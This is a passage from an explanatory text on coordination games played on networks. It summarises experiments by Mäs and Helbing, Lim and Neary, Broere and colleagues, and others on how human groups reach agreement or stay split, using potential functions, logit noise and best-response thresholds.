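Agreement on one colour and a split in which everyone chooses their favourite are both equilibria at either bonus. In the first round, 78 per cent of people in the two experiments chose their favourite, so play began near the split. With a bonus of 1, all three groups soon agreed on one colour and kept it until round 150. With a bonus of 3, all three groups stayed split. In both cases, play ended in the state with the highest potential.

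The barriers help explain the difference. Suppose people move one at a time from the split to a single colour. With a bonus of 1, the first person to switch loses 1 unit, and each person who follows in order round the ring gains at least 1. With a bonus of 3, the first person loses 3 and the next eight lose 1 each, so the potential falls by 11 before it rises. The participants moved simultaneously, but mistakes are still much rarer with the larger bonus. At β = 1.5, a group in the split state makes between three and four mistakes per round with a bonus of 1, and about one every five rounds with a bonus of 3.

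The groups with a bonus of 1 are the stronger evidence, because they left an equilibrium for one with higher potential. The groups with a bonus of 3 started near the highest potential, so they might have stayed there with or without noise. Starting them on a single colour would be a better test, because the barrier from there is only 1 and a group that follows the logit rule should soon split.

Lim and Neary's third game had the opposite result. Group A had 15 members with a threshold of 0.42, and group B had five with a threshold of 0.8. The potential P is higher when everyone plays 0 (P = 0) than when everyone plays 1 (P = −5.7), so logit mistakes favour all-0 in the long run. Uniform mistakes favour all-1, which is what the participants ended up playing.

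The starting point could explain this even if mistakes are not uniform. If each group begins on its favourite, as participants nearly did in the first game, a member of B sees 15 people choosing 1, just below the 15.2 needed to prefer it. One mistake by a member of B is then enough to start a move to all-1, while a move to all-0 requires seven mistakes by members of A in the same round.

Two hundred rounds may be too few to reveal the long-run outcome, because play on a complete network can take far longer to move between equilibria. But Lim and Neary's sessions show that people leave equilibria. In each session, play moved 5 to 27 times from states where best responses lead to one equilibrium to states where they lead to another. In the first game, three deviations in the same round are enough to move play out of the split in either direction.

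### People stop swapping

In their second experiment, Mäs and Helbing rearranged the links so that all four of each person's neighbours favoured the other colour. This makes the network bipartite, so if everyone starts with their favourite colour and then best-responds simultaneously, all 20 people switch colours in every round.

Adding logit mistakes does not stop the swapping when the bonus is 1. At β = 1.5, the model still predicts that it will last for all 150 rounds. The two halves of the doubled network settle on the same colour if people agree and on different colours if they swap. When equal numbers of people favour each colour, these two outcomes have the same potential, so noise does not make agreement more likely than swapping.

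With a bonus of 1, all three groups of people instead quickly agreed on a colour. With a bonus of 3, four groups swapped only briefly before agreeing, though one of them later split into segments of different colours after a deviation. Mäs and Helbing had predicted that people would stop best-responding once they saw their neighbours change colour every round, because best response assumes that neighbours will stay put. Best response can therefore predict about 96 per cent of individual choices correctly and still predict the wrong group behaviour.

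### When the network favours a split

The participants in these rings had opposing preferences. Mäs and Helbing contrast this with earlier network experiments, including those by Siegfried Berninghaus and colleagues and by Alessandra Cassar, in which everyone received the same payoff for a given choice. In *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2019) also gave participants opposing preferences, but varied the network. In each of 12 sessions, 20 people played 20 rounds on each of three networks. One network was random, one had tight clusters and one had a few people with many links. Each network had a fifth of the possible links.

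Half the people favoured blue and half yellow. A person earned 10 points for each match on their favourite colour, 8 for each match on the other colour, and nothing for a mismatch. After each round, people learned their payoff and how many neighbours had chosen each colour. The table covers the last five rounds. Disagreement is the share of blue choices times the share of yellow choices, so it is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.25 if the choices split evenly.

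| Network | Sessions that had settled | Average disagreement | Choices a learning model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 of 12 | 0.116 | 59% |
| Clustered | 12 of 12 | 0.183 | 76% |
| Centralised | 12 of 12 | 0.024 | 96% |

Players on the clustered network usually settled into a lasting split, while those on the centralised one came close to full agreement. The theory of cohesive groups predicts such splits, because players will keep the colour they like less if at least 5/9 of their neighbours choose it. However, the difference in disagreement between the clustered and random networks was not statistically significant, and half the random sessions were still changing when play stopped.

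The potential may also explain why the centralised network was the easiest to predict. People have a threshold of 4/9 for their favourite colour and 5/9 for the other. The potential of all-blue therefore exceeds that of all-yellow by 1/18 of the difference between the total number of neighbours of the people who favour blue and the total for those who favour yellow. A few well-connected people can decide which total is larger, but when everyone has a similar number of neighbours, the totals are close. The learning model predicted the final colour in 10 of the 12 sessions on the centralised network, and in the other two nearly everyone chose the colour it had not predicted.

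In the combined data from all three networks, people with more neighbours chose their favourite more often. So did people with an even number of neighbours, as the threshold rule predicts. Under that rule, a person needs two neighbours choosing their favourite in order to prefer it, whether they have four neighbours (half) or three (two thirds). Neither effect appeared consistently within the individual networks.

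Clustering does not always help people reach the efficient outcome. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) compared a highly clustered network with a random one. Simulated players reached the efficient outcome more often on the clustered network, but people in the laboratory did not. The participants did not follow pure best response, and simulations that used their actual rule matched the laboratory results.

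### Groups that earn nothing unless everyone agrees

In the games so far, people earn something from each neighbour they match. *Local majority-with-inertia rule can explain global consensus dynamics* (Gaisbauer, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese, 2022) reports an experiment that instead paid a bonus only if a whole group agreed. It had 342 online groups of seven people. Each group had up to 50 rounds to agree on a colour, and people saw only their neighbours' last choices. The bonus started at 50 cents and fell by a cent per round. In some groups, one person earned another 50 cents if the group chose a particular colour. In others, two people were each offered this extra reward, but for opposite colours.

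With these payoffs, a person who switches colour earns an immediate bonus only if the other six people already agree, so myopic best response usually leaves people indifferent. But a rule of following the majority of one's neighbours, and keeping one's colour if they are tied, predicted about three quarters of the choices of people who had no favourite. This rule is the best response at q = 1/2 in the network game, with the usual convention for ties. People apparently use it to coordinate even when they earn nothing from individual links.

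Early in the game, people were less inclined to follow a local majority whose members had not recently changed colour. This reluctance can help a group leave a split in which best responders would get stuck. People with a favourite colour became more willing to give it up as time passed and as more of their neighbours opposed it.

More links helped groups reach consensus only when people didn't have conflicting favourites. Groups on random networks with 14 links reached consensus at about 3.1 times the rate of those with 8 links when nobody had a favourite, and at 4.5 times the rate when one person did. When two people had opposite favourites, the rates for 14 and 8 links were almost the same.

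Only 5 per cent of groups with one favourite and 3 per cent of those with two opposed favourites reached the 50-round limit without agreeing. But another 19 and 33 per cent, respectively, ended early because someone left. Slower groups had more time to lose a member, so the true rate of deadlock may be higher.

In *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree*, Gradwohl, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese (2023) asked 244 online groups of six to agree on a colour and gave each participant a favourite. The links that determined who could see whose colour stayed fixed, changed at random each round or were chosen by the participants. Some participants chose two people to watch, while others chose two people who would see their colour, so one person could influence another without being influenced in return. About 69 per cent of groups agreed within 50 rounds, 26 per cent lost a member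 and 5 per cent did not agree in time. Among the groups that agreed, when four people favoured one colour and two the other, the majority's colour won 84 per cent of the time.

People who could choose their links tended to avoid those who already agreed with them. When they chose who would see their colour, the odds of picking someone who agreed were about half the odds of picking someone who disagreed. This prevented clusters of like-minded people from forming. Groups that chose their links reached consensus at 1.7 times the rate of groups with fixed links. They were not reliably faster than groups whose links changed at random, so some of the gain may come from seeing different people each round.
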